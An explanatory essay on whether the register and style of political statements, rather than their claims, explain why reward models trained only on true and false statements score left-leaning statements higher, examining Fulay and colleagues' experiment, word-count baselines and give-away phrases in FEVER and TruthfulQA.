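# Could register and style explain the political lean of language models trained on truth?

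## The puzzle, and what is meant by register and style

Language models trained only to tell plain facts from falsehoods tend to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found this lean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training set they tried, even after removing openly political examples from the training data. Nobody has yet established why this happens.

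The proposed explanations divide roughly into those based on what political statements claim and those based on how people word them. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues from the claims that a model trained for truthfulness learns to accept scientific consensus, which on climate or public health is closer to liberal positions. Hagendorff ran no experiment to test this. The explanation based on wording is that reliable sources, such as encyclopedias and public-health notices, are written alike in some respects, and a model might learn that manner of writing along with the facts or instead of them. If one political side writes that way more often, its statements would score higher whatever they claimed. Fulay and colleagues considered a simple form of this idea, found little support for it, and left the origin of the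 lean "in need of further research".

### From base model to reward model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit an enormous quantity of text well, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which captures regularities of grammar and fact, and also of who tends to write what, but which developers have not yet adapted to a task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The report's example is a general model that developers train further on radiological images.

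A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to read a text and return a single number as its score. Developers normally use these scores to train a second model to write answers that score well. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers usually make a reward model by adding one small layer on top of a language model. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the values in the model's final internal representation of the text.

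No one tells the reward model what number a given text deserves. The training data consist of pairs, a preferred text and a rejected one, and in ordinary reward models people have done the preferring. In a truth-trained model the preferred text is simply the true statement and the rejected text the false one. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is then for each pair

L = −log σ(r(true) − r(false))

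where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The value of σ for a pair is the probability, according to the model, that the true statement is the preferred one.

Early in training, a reward model might give the true statement "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain top" a score of 0.2 and the false statement "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain top" a score of 1.0. The difference is −0.8, σ is 0.31, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 1.17. If later training reverses the two scores, the difference is 0.8, σ is 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.37. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores. A left lean is also relative, meaning that left-leaning statements score higher on average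 than right-leaning statements on matched topics.

Truth enters this formula only as a label on one member of each pair. Any difference between the members that recurs across many pairs can bring the loss down, whether it lies in the facts or in something incidental such as length. A little algebra shows how. Write h for the internal representation of a text and w for the weights of the added layer, so that r = w·h. One step of training then moves w by an amount proportional to

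σ(r(false) − r(true)) × (h(true) − h(false))

Anything the two representations have in common cancels out of the bracket, so only their differences gain or lose weight. The weights change fastest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In the water example, the multiplier falls from 0.69 to 0.31 once the scores have reversed. This is a simplification, since training usually alters the layers underneath as well.

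### Register, style, genre and stance

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use". They describe a register by its situation, its common words and structures, and the function that connects the two. In face-to-face conversation, people address each other and talk about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are frequent. These features are rare in news reports because a reporter addresses no one in particular and normally leaves out personal feelings. In this scheme, the features follow from the situation. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, adopts the same order but notes that much computational work ignores it and uses "register" for any loosely defined type of text.

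According to Biber and Conrad, registers differ in how often features occur, and very few have a feature found in no other register. News reports contain some pronouns, for example, and conversations contain plenty of nouns. A sentence of fifteen or twenty words is therefore weak evidence of any register, and the political statements on which Fulay and colleagues tested their models are typically single sentences. Over the nearly 14,000 pairs in that test set, however, even a slight difference in frequency could shift the averages. In Biber and Conrad's account, a register can also contain narrower registers, as academic prose contains medical research articles, and those articles contain methods sections. "What a reliable source sounds like" might therefore refer to something as broad as edited prose or something much narrower, and the style explanation does not by itself specify which.

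Genre concerns the conventional structure of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Argamon, following Biber, writes that register shows in grammar and word choice, while genre shows largely in how the discourse is organized. An isolated political statement shows almost none of this structure. But a base model was trained on whole documents, so genre may well have helped it learn which wordings go with which kinds of source.

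"Style" is an awkward term because researchers define it differently. Biber and Conrad use it for the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, reserves it for an individual's use of language, and observes that "conversation" can label a register, a style or a genre depending on the sentence. Researchers who work on language software use the term even more loosely. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, point out that the task known as "style transfer" includes formality, which is closer to register, and even sentiment, which is arguably content. The question about language models needs a broad definition, but not that broad. Here, style is how a text words something, as opposed to what it claims, and register is the part of style that belongs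 to situations and institutions. The impersonal phrasing of a laboratory report is therefore both style and register, while one writer's fondness for semicolons is only style.

Stance, finally, is the political position that a text takes, whatever its wording. (Linguists also use the word for expressions of attitude and certainty, which is a different matter.) The minimum wage supplies an example in which stance and register come apart:

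| Claim | In the register of a policy brief | In the register of casual talk |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning: a higher minimum wage costs jobs | An increase in the minimum wage reduces the hiring of inexperienced workers. | If you raise the minimum wage, places won't hire as many people who are starting out. |
| Left-leaning: a higher minimum wage costs no jobs | An increase in the minimum wage leaves the hiring of inexperienced workers unchanged. | If you raise the minimum wage, places will hire just as many people who are starting out. |

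The sentences in each row make the same claim in different words. For example, "an increase in" becomes "if you raise", and "the hiring of inexperienced workers" becomes a clause about places and people. The sentences in each column take opposite stances in nearly the same wording.

In real text, a change of register can also change the claim. A genuine policy brief would probably say that a higher minimum wage "is associated with" reduced hiring, which fits the register better but is a weaker claim. Anyone who rewrites a statement in another register has to watch for such changes. Fulay and colleagues found a mismatch between stance and register in their own test set, in a right-leaning statement that parents should be free to choose early childhood education in line with their values. They judged it to express a conservative belief "in a register more typical of the left". This assumes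 that the left has a typical register, which is one of the things the style explanation has to show.

### The explanation as a chain

Laid out in full, the style explanation consists of three links.

1. Truth training rewards certain features of wording.
2. Those features are commoner in one side's political writing, in this case the left's.
3. The model's scores for political statements follow those features.

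All three must hold, and a rough formula shows why. Treat wording as a single yes-or-no matter, so that each political statement either is or is not in the register of a reliable source. Let p_L and p_R be the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that are. Let b be the number of points that this register adds to a political statement's score, and a the number of points that a left-leaning stance adds regardless of wording. Then

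left lean = a + b × (p_L − p_R)

Suppose 60% of the left-leaning statements and 40% of the right-leaning ones are in the register, and the register adds half a point to a statement's score. Wording then contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points to the lean. If the two sides use the register equally often, the contribution is zero however strongly the model rewards it. The contribution is also zero if the register adds nothing to the score of a political statement, even if the left clearly uses it more often. This could happen if the model had learned to reward formal wording in answers to science questions but not in political opinions. And unless truth training made the model reward the register in political statements, style may explain a lean, but not one that truth training produced.

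The formula also allows style to explain only part of the lean. If the observed lean in this invented example were 0.3 points, wording would account for a third of it, and something about the claims themselves would have to account for the rest. In a strong version of the style explanation, a is close to zero. Statements like the one on early childhood education should then score about as well as left-leaning statements in the same register, and the lean should reverse on any topic where the right sounds more like a reliable source than the left does.

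### Two accounts of where the reward for wording comes from

Training a language model on truth could reward a register in two ways, and people who discuss "the style hypothesis" do not always say which they mean.

On the training-pair account, the true and false training examples differ in style, and the model learns the difference. Fulay and colleagues illustrate this with negation. If words like "no" and "not" appear more often in false statements, a reward model may learn to give statements containing them lower scores, and if right-leaning statements also contain more of these words, they will score lower too. One would have to inspect a real training set to see whether it has such a pattern, and in which direction. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) mentions that "no" is often the correct reply in TruthfulQA, a set of questions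 designed to draw out false answers, which would have the opposite effect.

The pretraining account places the association earlier, in the base model. It builds on what Joshi and colleagues call the persona hypothesis. A base model learns from many sources, some mostly truthful and others mostly not, and the truthful ones resemble one another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of the BBC and the *New York Times*, which share both beliefs and a similar way of writing. According to the hypothesis, the base model learns to represent such sources as a group, and fine-tuning on true answers then moves the model's behaviour towards that of the whole group. Joshi and colleagues do not commit to a view on which shared features define the group, and their hypothesis is not about politics. The pretraining account adds the claims that register is one of those features and that the effect extends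 to political text.

On this account, the lean will appear even if the training pairs match perfectly in style. A true statement resembles what reliable sources assert, so it differs from its false partner along whatever internal dimension the base model uses to represent such sources. Training cancels what the two statements share but keeps this difference, so the dimension gains weight. The same dimension also responds to the register of reliable sources, because the two occurred together in the pretraining text. A political statement in that register is then rewarded even if it asserts no established fact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) separately supports the general idea that base models can pass on leanings in this way.

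The two accounts differ only in their explanation of how truth training comes to reward wording. Both require that the left use the rewarded register more and that political scores track that register, so evidence that left and right word the same topics alike would refute both. Both can also be true, with the contribution of each varying from one training set to another.

Two experiments could help distinguish the training-pair account from the pretraining account. In the first, a researcher rewrites every false example to match its true partner in style, then fine-tunes the same base model on the new pairs. If the lean is undiminished, the training-pair account fails for that data, and the result is what the pretraining account predicted. In the second, a network with no pretraining learns from the original pairs. If it shows the full lean, the effect doesn't require pretraining, and the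 training-pair account still stands.

As a test, Fulay and colleagues trained an n-gram baseline, a simple classifier that uses only counts of short word sequences and learns only from the pairs. Its failure to show a lean like that of the reward models is evidence against the training-pair account, at least for differences of style that sequences of up to three words can capture. The result doesn't test the pretraining account, because the classifier has no base model.

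## The experiment that found a left lean in truth-trained reward models

Developers who turn a base model into an assistant usually reward several qualities at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and any of these could make the finished model lean left. Earlier research had found that base models lean somewhat to the right and move left during fine-tuning, so Fulay and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of these qualities. They trained reward models only on true and false statements, kept the subject matter as far from politics as they could, and then had the models score political statements.

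### Training on truth alone

Fulay and colleagues built all the truth-trained models in the study from Pythia, a family of openly released base models that lets researchers compare similar models of different sizes. They used three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (internal weights), and fine-tuned each one separately on four datasets. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times, each time training on a different random 80% of the data and holding back the rest. They estimate that the 60 runs took about 20 hours on a graphics processor.

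The four datasets represent different notions of truth:

| Dataset | Content | How true and false texts pair up | Political examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | A correct and an incorrect answer to one question | 201 |
| FEVER | Claims about people, films and other entities | A true and a false claim for one topic | 111 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | A correct and an incorrect answer to one question | 35 |
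| Generated facts | Basic facts and falsehoods about the world | At random | 13 |

For the last of these, the team asked GPT-4 and Gemini for non-political true and false statements of roughly equal length. They grouped several thousand of them into 2,000 clusters by meaning and kept one true and one false statement from each, for a total of 4,000. They inspected several hundred by hand and judged 90–95% of those to be objectively true or false and the rest more subjective.

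During training, each text was presented as the answer to a question, so the models learned to judge answers rather than free-standing sentences. SciQ and TruthfulQA supply their own questions, and the generated facts were all paired with "Can you tell me a true statement?" Fulay and colleagues do not state what question, if any, preceded the political statements they scored later. The omission is minor, but the presence or wording of a question could affect whether a preference for some register learned from answers about science would carry over to political opinions.

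Political content in the training data could be an obvious explanation for a left lean, so the team looked for it. They used GPT-4 to generate keywords for a standard list of political topics, searched the datasets for them and read every hit. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. A second search, which used GPT-3 to check 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. Few of the flagged examples had any potential leaning. One that did was a SciQ-style question about the main cause of recent global warming, with the answer "human actions". Before training the models, the team removed the political examples they had found.

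This makes it unlikely that the models simply learned left-wing answers from their training data. However, the search could not detect whether apolitical facts were worded like political statements, and the style explanation depends on that resemblance.

### The political statements

To measure political lean, Fulay and colleagues needed many left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The existing sets were too small, so they had GPT-3.5 write a new one, TwinViews-13k, which contains 13,855 pairs. One pair has "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" on the left and "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers" on the right.

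For a test of the style explanation, it matters a great deal how closely the two halves of such pairs match in wording. In the body of their paper, the team write that they instructed GPT-3.5 to keep the statements as similar as possible in style and length. The prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. It asks for 50 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each with a topic, in a particular data format, and for nothing else. Either the printed prompt is incomplete or GPT-3.5 never received the instruction. (The prompt for the generated facts does ask for roughly equal length, so the two may have become mixed up in the writing.)

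The team also concede that they "cannot entirely rule out the possibility of a systematic bias in the style", but they are reassured that TwinViews contains many differently phrased statements on similar topics. Accidental differences in phrasing do average out over thousands of pairs, but averaging would not remove the difference if GPT-3.5 habitually gave one side a different register. In the sample of pairs that the team print, for instance, two left-leaning statements describe something that "is necessary to address" a social problem, a phrase familiar from policy reports, and no right-leaning statement uses it. The sample is too small to establish a pattern across all 13,855 pairs, but it illustrates the kind of difference to look for.

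The audits of TwinViews checked the statements' political stance. Two of the researchers read random samples and found that every statement took a political position appropriate to its side. The researchers then used a small language model, Gemma-2B-instruct, to estimate the probability that each statement was liberal and the probability that it was conservative. The correct label received an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and 0.65 for right-leaning ones. When they repeated the exercise on 300 pairs with a version of GPT-3.5, the wrong label came up as a likely answer for only four left-leaning and six right-leaning statements.

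Gemma gave right-leaning statements an average probability of 0.30 of being liberal, but left-leaning statements only 0.12 of being conservative. When Fulay and colleagues read the statements whose probabilities fit their labels least, they found few real mismatches of stance and more cases of a suitable opinion in the other side's style, like the statement on early childhood education discussed above. A tendency to answer "liberal" too readily may therefore not fully explain Gemma's results. If GPT-3.5 often wrote conservative opinions in a liberal style, then left and right sound more alike in TwinViews than in real political writing, and style could explain less of the lean on this test set.

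The statements in each pair also share a topic but make separate claims, rather than opposite claims about the same point. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement predicts jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one objects that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A model could prefer one of them for its content, its vocabulary or both. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a study of the political answers that language models give, used a tighter method, in which GPT-4 reversed existing survey statements to reflect the other side. The study also reran its analysis with a second model, Llama 3.1, in case GPT-4 had introduced a bias of its own, whereas TwinViews relies on a single generator.

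### Eleven cases out of twelve

In 11 of the 12 cases, the truth-trained models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Fulay and colleagues identify the exception only in a bar chart.

If each case were an independent coin toss, 11 or more of the 12 would come out left about 0.3% of the time. But the cases are not independent. They all use the same political statements and only three base models, so a quirk of TwinViews or Pythia would affect many of them. The count does make it unlikely that the lean comes from a peculiarity of one truthfulness dataset. It probably comes from something the cases have in common, such as an association already present in the Pythia models, a feature of TwinViews, or a trait that all four datasets share.

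In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, Fulay described being particularly surprised that the choice of dataset didn't change the direction of the lean. The article gives two possible explanations. One is that no dataset is completely objective, even one curated as a benchmark. The other is that the models already associate truth with certain political leanings, and fine-tuning on fairly neutral facts strengthens the association. The second explanation is close to the pretraining account, but it doesn't specify whether the association comes from the register of the statements or from their content. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist outside the team, suggested something related in MIT News' *Study*. Kim said that language models learn "entangled representations", so training them for one purpose can bring out unintended biases.

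Two omissions make the result harder to interpret. First, Fulay and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset but do not report how often the models ranked those unseen pairs correctly. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 160-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, learned to recognise true statements at all. The researchers acknowledge that their models may have learned "dataset artifacts rather than a true notion of truth versus falsehood".

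They also report no control run with shuffled labels. Shuffling makes the preferred member of each pair true only half the time, so the model has no truth to learn. Any lean in that run would show how far a Pythia reward model leans by chance on these statements. The agreement between datasets suggests that the observed lean is larger than chance would produce, but a control would have shown how much larger. Comparing the model before and after training can't replace this control, because a base model has no layer for computing a score until someone adds and trains one.

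### Model size

The lean was usually greater in larger models. *Large Means Left* (2025) found the same tendency with a different method, comparing language models' responses to political statements with the positions of political parties. The gap between agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning parties was widest in models with 70 billion parameters, smaller in those with 32 billion, and narrowest in those with 7 or 8 billion.

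Among the truth-trained models, only the comparison between the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models isolates the effect of size. Fulay and colleagues trained both with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, but they adjusted all the weights of the 160-million-parameter model. A difference between that model and the larger two could therefore come from the training method.

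Even a clear effect of model size would not favour one explanation over another. A larger model has probably learned more about which registers go with which sources, as the pretraining account requires. It has probably also learned more facts, including ones experts agree on, as Hagendorff's argument requires. It may also just have learned the training task better.

### The lean topic by topic

The variation between topics is more informative. Fulay and colleagues fitted a linear regression, a formula that predicts a statement's score from a few of its properties:

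score = model effect + topic effect + β × R + γ(topic) × R + error

Here R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The model effect accounts for some models giving higher scores to everything, and the topic effect accounts for some topics getting higher scores overall. The main effect β is the part of the score gap between right- and left-leaning statements that applies to every topic, and the interaction γ is the extra amount for one topic. The gap on a given topic is β + γ, and a negative sum means that the left-leaning statements scored higher.

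For the truth-trained models β is −0.050. On labour unions γ is −0.182, so the gap is −0.050 − 0.182 = −0.232. On the death penalty γ is +0.201, so the gap is +0.151 and the right-leaning statements scored higher. The same sum for all 15 topics in the published table gives:

| Topic | Interaction (γ) | Right minus left (β + γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 |
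| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.051 | −0.101 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.072 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Gun control | +0.005 | −0.045 |
| Infrastructure | +0.013 | −0.037 |
| Minimum wage | +0.036 | −0.014 |
| Animal rights | +0.037 | −0.013 |
| Higher education | +0.063 | +0.013 |
| Healthcare | +0.067 | +0.017 |
| Education | +0.073 | +0.023 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 |
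| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 |

The interactions are easy to misread on their own. Minimum wage, for example, has a positive interaction, but its total is slightly to the left. The published significance levels also apply to the interactions, so they indicate whether a topic differs from the main effect, not whether left or right scores higher on it. Assuming the team coded its variables in the usual way, one can calculate approximate errors for the totals. By that calculation, the first seven topics in the table clearly lean left, taxation and the death penalty lean right, and the other six have no clear lean. Even these results are probably less certain than the errors suggest, because 12 models scored the same statements and the errors may not account for that overlap.

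These gaps are small. For a pair of statements on labour unions with the average gap of 0.232, the function σ from the training formula gives the left-leaning one a 56% probability of being preferred. The simple average gap over the 15 topics is 0.039 in favour of the left, which corresponds to a probability of 51%.

A style explanation has to account for the reversals as well as the average lean. In its strong version, where stance itself adds nothing, the lean can reverse only on topics where right-leaning statements sound more like a reliable source than left-leaning ones do. That would have to be true of both taxation and the death penalty. It is quite plausible for taxation, since an argument that lower rates encourage investment sounds more like an economics textbook than an argument that the rich should pay their fair share does. It is harder to see why the register should favour the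 right on the death penalty at all, let alone so strongly.

The register explanation also has to account for the size of the swings between topics. Suppose the register is worth half a point, as in the invented example above. Left-leaning statements would then have to use it 46 percentage points more often than right-leaning ones on unions, and 30 percentage points less often on the death penalty, even though the same generator produced both sets. If the register is worth more than half a point, the required differences are smaller, but nobody has measured its value. One could easily test the explanation by rating the register of the TwinViews statements topic by topic and seeing whether the differences match the table.

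Many of the results could also be explained without appealing to reliable sources, because the lower score often goes to the side that typically opposes whatever the topic names. The right tends to oppose unions, gun control and higher immigration, and the left opposes the death penalty. A model that had learned to give lower scores to statements that reject or criticize something would produce much of the table. Taxation does not fit this pattern, and neither does income inequality, which the left opposes.

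The table also fits poorly with explanations based on claims. If truth-trained models favour the left because they have absorbed scientific consensus, climate change should show one of the largest gaps, but its gap is less than a third of the gap on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about interests and values.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

Fulay and colleagues also scored TwinViews with three reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three favoured the left-leaning statements, and the lean again grew with size, from OpenAssistant's model (under half a billion parameters) to RAFT's (3 billion) to UltraRM's (13 billion). But, as the team point out, the models also differ in their base models, data and training methods, so this ordering is weak evidence about the effect of size.

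The main effect in the regression for these models is −0.516, about ten times the figure for the truth-trained models, but their lean isn't necessarily ten times as strong. The training formula doesn't fix how widely a model's scores vary on texts unlike those it trained on, and longer or more confident training can stretch the whole scale. Suppose one model scores left-leaning statements 0.1 points higher on average, and its scores typically vary by 0.2 points. Another scores them 1 point higher, but its scores vary by 5 points. The second model has a larger raw gap but a much weaker lean. The team therefore divided each preference-trained model's gap by the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread, before comparing the three.

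The regressions lack this protection because they pool the raw scores of several models. The model effect removes differences in average score but not in spread, so a model with widely spread scores has more influence on the coefficients than the rest. Some of the 12 cases may therefore have affected the topic table above more than others.

Comparing the topics on which each group of models leans most is safer than comparing the raw size of the leans. The preference-trained models lean furthest left on climate change and animal rights. They also favour the left on the death penalty, where the truth-trained models favour the right. Taxation is the only topic on which the preference-trained models favour the right. Over all 15 topics, the correlation between the two sets of interactions is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The estimates for the preference-trained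 models are imprecise, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a single mechanism produced both leans, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repetition of the truth-training experiment on base models newer than Pythia, which dates from 2023. The team told Communications of the ACM about a follow-up that would examine whether the models' internal representations of political statements are related to their representations of true and false statements, but it doesn't appear to have been published either. Such a study would provide direct evidence about the pretraining account.

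The closest follow-up from the same group, *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), tested how two GPT-4o and two Claude models voted on policies. On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination, free trade and the safety of genetically modified food, every model's default vote matched the experts. On contested policies, the default votes were more often liberal than conservative. The models then voted on behalf of invented American voters. When GPT-4o predicted how these people would vote on the contested policies, its predictions matched its own default votes 63% of the time. When it judged what would serve them best in the long term, the figure rose to 83%, and the other three models moved in the same direction. So a lean can grow when a model is asked for its judgement instead of a prediction. But developers trained these finished commercial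 models for many purposes, so the experiment cannot isolate the contribution of truthfulness.

Other researchers have since studied existing reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* measured whose opinions these models reflect and found that they matched those of several demographic groups poorly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared reward models built on different base models. Neither study trained a model on truth alone, so the evidence that truth training causes a left lean still comes only from three Pythia models and one set of generated political statements.

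## Whether the training pairs teach style: word counts and give-away phrases

To test the training-pair account, Fulay and colleagues trained a baseline n-gram classifier on each of the four truthfulness datasets and used it to score the TwinViews statements. If these classifiers had leaned the way the reward models did, differences in wording would have been enough to produce the lean.

### How the baseline turns counts into a score

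The baseline breaks each statement into single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three. "Taxes should not rise", for example, yields four single words, three pairs and two triples. A standard method called naive Bayes then compares how common each sequence is in the true and the false training statements:

log-odds of truth = log(P(true) / P(false)) + Σ n(s) × log(P(s | true) / P(s | false))

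Here n(s) is the number of times the sequence s occurs in the statement, and P(s | true) is the share of sequences in the true training statements that are s. If the training set has equal numbers of true and false statements, the first term is zero. The method is called "naive" because it treats each sequence as independent of the others.

Suppose "not" makes up 50 of every 10,000 sequences in the true statements and 150 of every 10,000 in the false ones. Each "not" in a new statement then changes its log-odds of being true by log(50/150), or about −1.1. This lowers an otherwise neutral statement's probability of being true from 50% to 25%. Now suppose that 15 of every 100 right-leaning statements contain one "not", but only 5 of every 100 left-leaning ones do. The left-leaning statements will score 0.10 × 1.1 = 0.11 higher in log-odds on average, although the classifier has learned nothing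 about politics. The real effect could be larger, because sequences such as "should not" and "should not be" can add further penalties for the same negation.

On the generated facts, the baseline showed a pattern like the reward models', and Fulay and colleagues think wording is perhaps the most likely explanation for that dataset. On FEVER, SciQ and TruthfulQA, the baseline's scores were not clearly related to the direction or size of the reward models' lean. The team concluded that style does not seem to explain most of the lean.

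A match on one dataset out of four is weak support for the style explanation. A baseline that leaned left or right at random would match a consistent left lean on at least one of four datasets about 94% of the time. The three mismatches are also hard to interpret, because the team do not report how well the baseline separated true statements from false ones. If it did barely better than chance on some dataset, it had learned little about wording that could carry over to politics.

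### What word counts can miss

A failed baseline rules out only the patterns it could have learned. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) for a related test, in which a classifier receives only part of each example. They built a dataset of sentence pairs in which two code words, one in each sentence, gave away the answer only in combination. A classifier restricted to one sentence could do no better than chance, even though one given both could be perfect.

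The n-gram baseline receives the whole statement, but it has no learned weight for words that never occurred in training. TwinViews contains many words, such as "subsidies" and "taxpayer", that are probably rare in science questions and in claims about actors. The baseline also doesn't represent grammar. "The committee rejected the proposal" and "A storm damaged the harbour" have the same sequence of parts of speech but share only the word "the". *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that language models learn to associate such sequences with particular subject areas, sometimes strongly enough to override the meaning of a prompt. A reward model might therefore respond to textbook-like grammar in a political statement that contains no textbook vocabulary.

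Some features of register depend on the whole sentence. A long noun phrase may sound authoritative in an impersonal sentence but awkward in one that begins with "I". Naive Bayes adds up each feature's contribution separately, so it can't learn that one feature's effect depends on another unless both fall within three words.

And because the baseline has no pretraining, its failure hardly counts against the pretraining account at all.

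### Give-away phrases in FEVER

One can also look for stylistic differences in the training pairs directly. Fulay and colleagues print about ten pairs from each dataset, and even these few show some clear differences in words that deny or exclude something:

| Dataset | Pairs printed | True statements with such a word | False statements with such a word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 10 | 0 | 7 | "only ever", "incapable of", "refused to" |
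| Generated facts | 10 | 0 | 4 | "do not", "cannot", "only" |
| TruthfulQA | 11 | 2 | 0 | "do not", "no such" |
| SciQ | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

The pattern in FEVER holds well beyond the printed sample. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a system normally compares a claim with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model, to sort claims into supported, refuted and undecidable from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

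Schuster and colleagues then searched the training claims for word pairs that were frequent and strongly associated with one label. Of the claims containing "refused to", 87% were refuted, as were 86% of those containing "only ever" and 83% of those containing "did not". They trace these phrases to the fact that people wrote the false claims by altering true ones. An easy way to make "Blake Edwards directed romance television and films" false is to write that Edwards "refused to direct anything".

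BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it might have identified some false claims using knowledge from there. To estimate how much this mattered, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of another classifier, one starting with pretrained word representations and the other with random ones. The first reached 57.3% accuracy and the second 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing needed no outside knowledge. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a claim-only model reached 79.1% on the simpler choice between true and false, which is closer to what the reward models learned.

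Such results show that a model could rely on give-away phrases but don't prove that it does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point for a similar task. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test set in which the phrases could not predict the label. They took 239 pairs of claim and evidence, wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each, and combined old and new in every way, making 956 pairs. Each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. With the evidence available, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on this set. When the researchers reweighted the training examples so that the phrases no longer predicted the label, accuracy recovered by only about 3 points, so the phrases probably account for part of the drop but perhaps not most of it.

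### TruthfulQA reverses the cue

In TruthfulQA, negation is a sign of truth, because the correct answer is often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured this in a version of the dataset with 790 pairs of answers:

| Feature | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "no" | 195 | 49 |
| Contain "not" | 96 | 38 |
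| Contain "nothing" | 61 | 0 |
| Open with a negation | 25% | 6% |
| Average length in words | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words, approximately | 5 | 2 |

On these counts, a naive Bayes classifier would add roughly 0.9 to the log-odds of truth for each "not", whereas the classifier in the invented example above subtracted 1.1. Hedges such as "probably" and "generally" are also more common in the true answers, but with only about one for every twenty true answers and one for every sixty false ones, they can't explain much of the difference between the two.

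Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, namely whether it opens with a negation, how many negations and hedges it contains, its length, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified the true answers 68.9% of the time. Without the two negation features, its accuracy fell to 58.2%. The same six features were only 54.8% accurate on FEVER, although FEVER has obvious give-aways. Namjoo and colleagues' list of negations doesn't include "refused", "incapable" or "only ever". A weak result from any such audit may therefore reflect the choice of features.

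Another flaw in TruthfulQA is better known but matters less here, because it depends on comparing answer options and a reward model scores one answer at a time. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post by the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly with the question hidden. The tree eliminates options that paraphrase one another and picks the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-answer version, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that they chose wrong answers that resembled the right ones in format and length where possible. Namjoo and colleagues audited this improved version, so the negation cue remained despite the attempt at matching. Fulay and colleagues trained on an earlier version, but the cue runs in the same direction in their printed examples.

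Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether models learn these cues from TruthfulQA, using a method close to how reward models are trained. They took nine language models, left their internal representations unchanged, and trained a single layer on top of each to separate true answers from false ones. They then tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. In one pair, the true answer plainly asserts that healthy organs eliminate toxins, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

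Five of the nine classifiers preferred the false answer more often than the true one. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly only 26.7% of the time. When the researchers removed the TruthfulQA pairs with the strongest cues and trained again, its accuracy rose to 45.0%, and four other classifiers improved by more than chance would explain. On 131 naturally worded pairs, this retraining made little difference.

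This is good evidence, at least on one dataset, for the first link of the style explanation, that a layer trained on truth can learn to reward wording. However, the reversed pairs exaggerate the problem. Their false answers are often convoluted, and an automatic check flagged more than a third of the 111 it examined for a change of meaning. The experiment didn't involve political statements, so it didn't test the other two links.

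### The same cues in political statements

The cues found in the training pairs are almost absent from the nine TwinViews pairs that Fulay and colleagues print. None of the eighteen statements contains a hedge or the words "no", "not" or "never", and none contains the FEVER phrases "only ever", "refused to" or "incapable of". The closest match is one "only", in a right-leaning statement about marriage. The left-leaning statements average 13.7 words and the right-leaning ones 12.7, a difference that could be due to chance in so few pairs.

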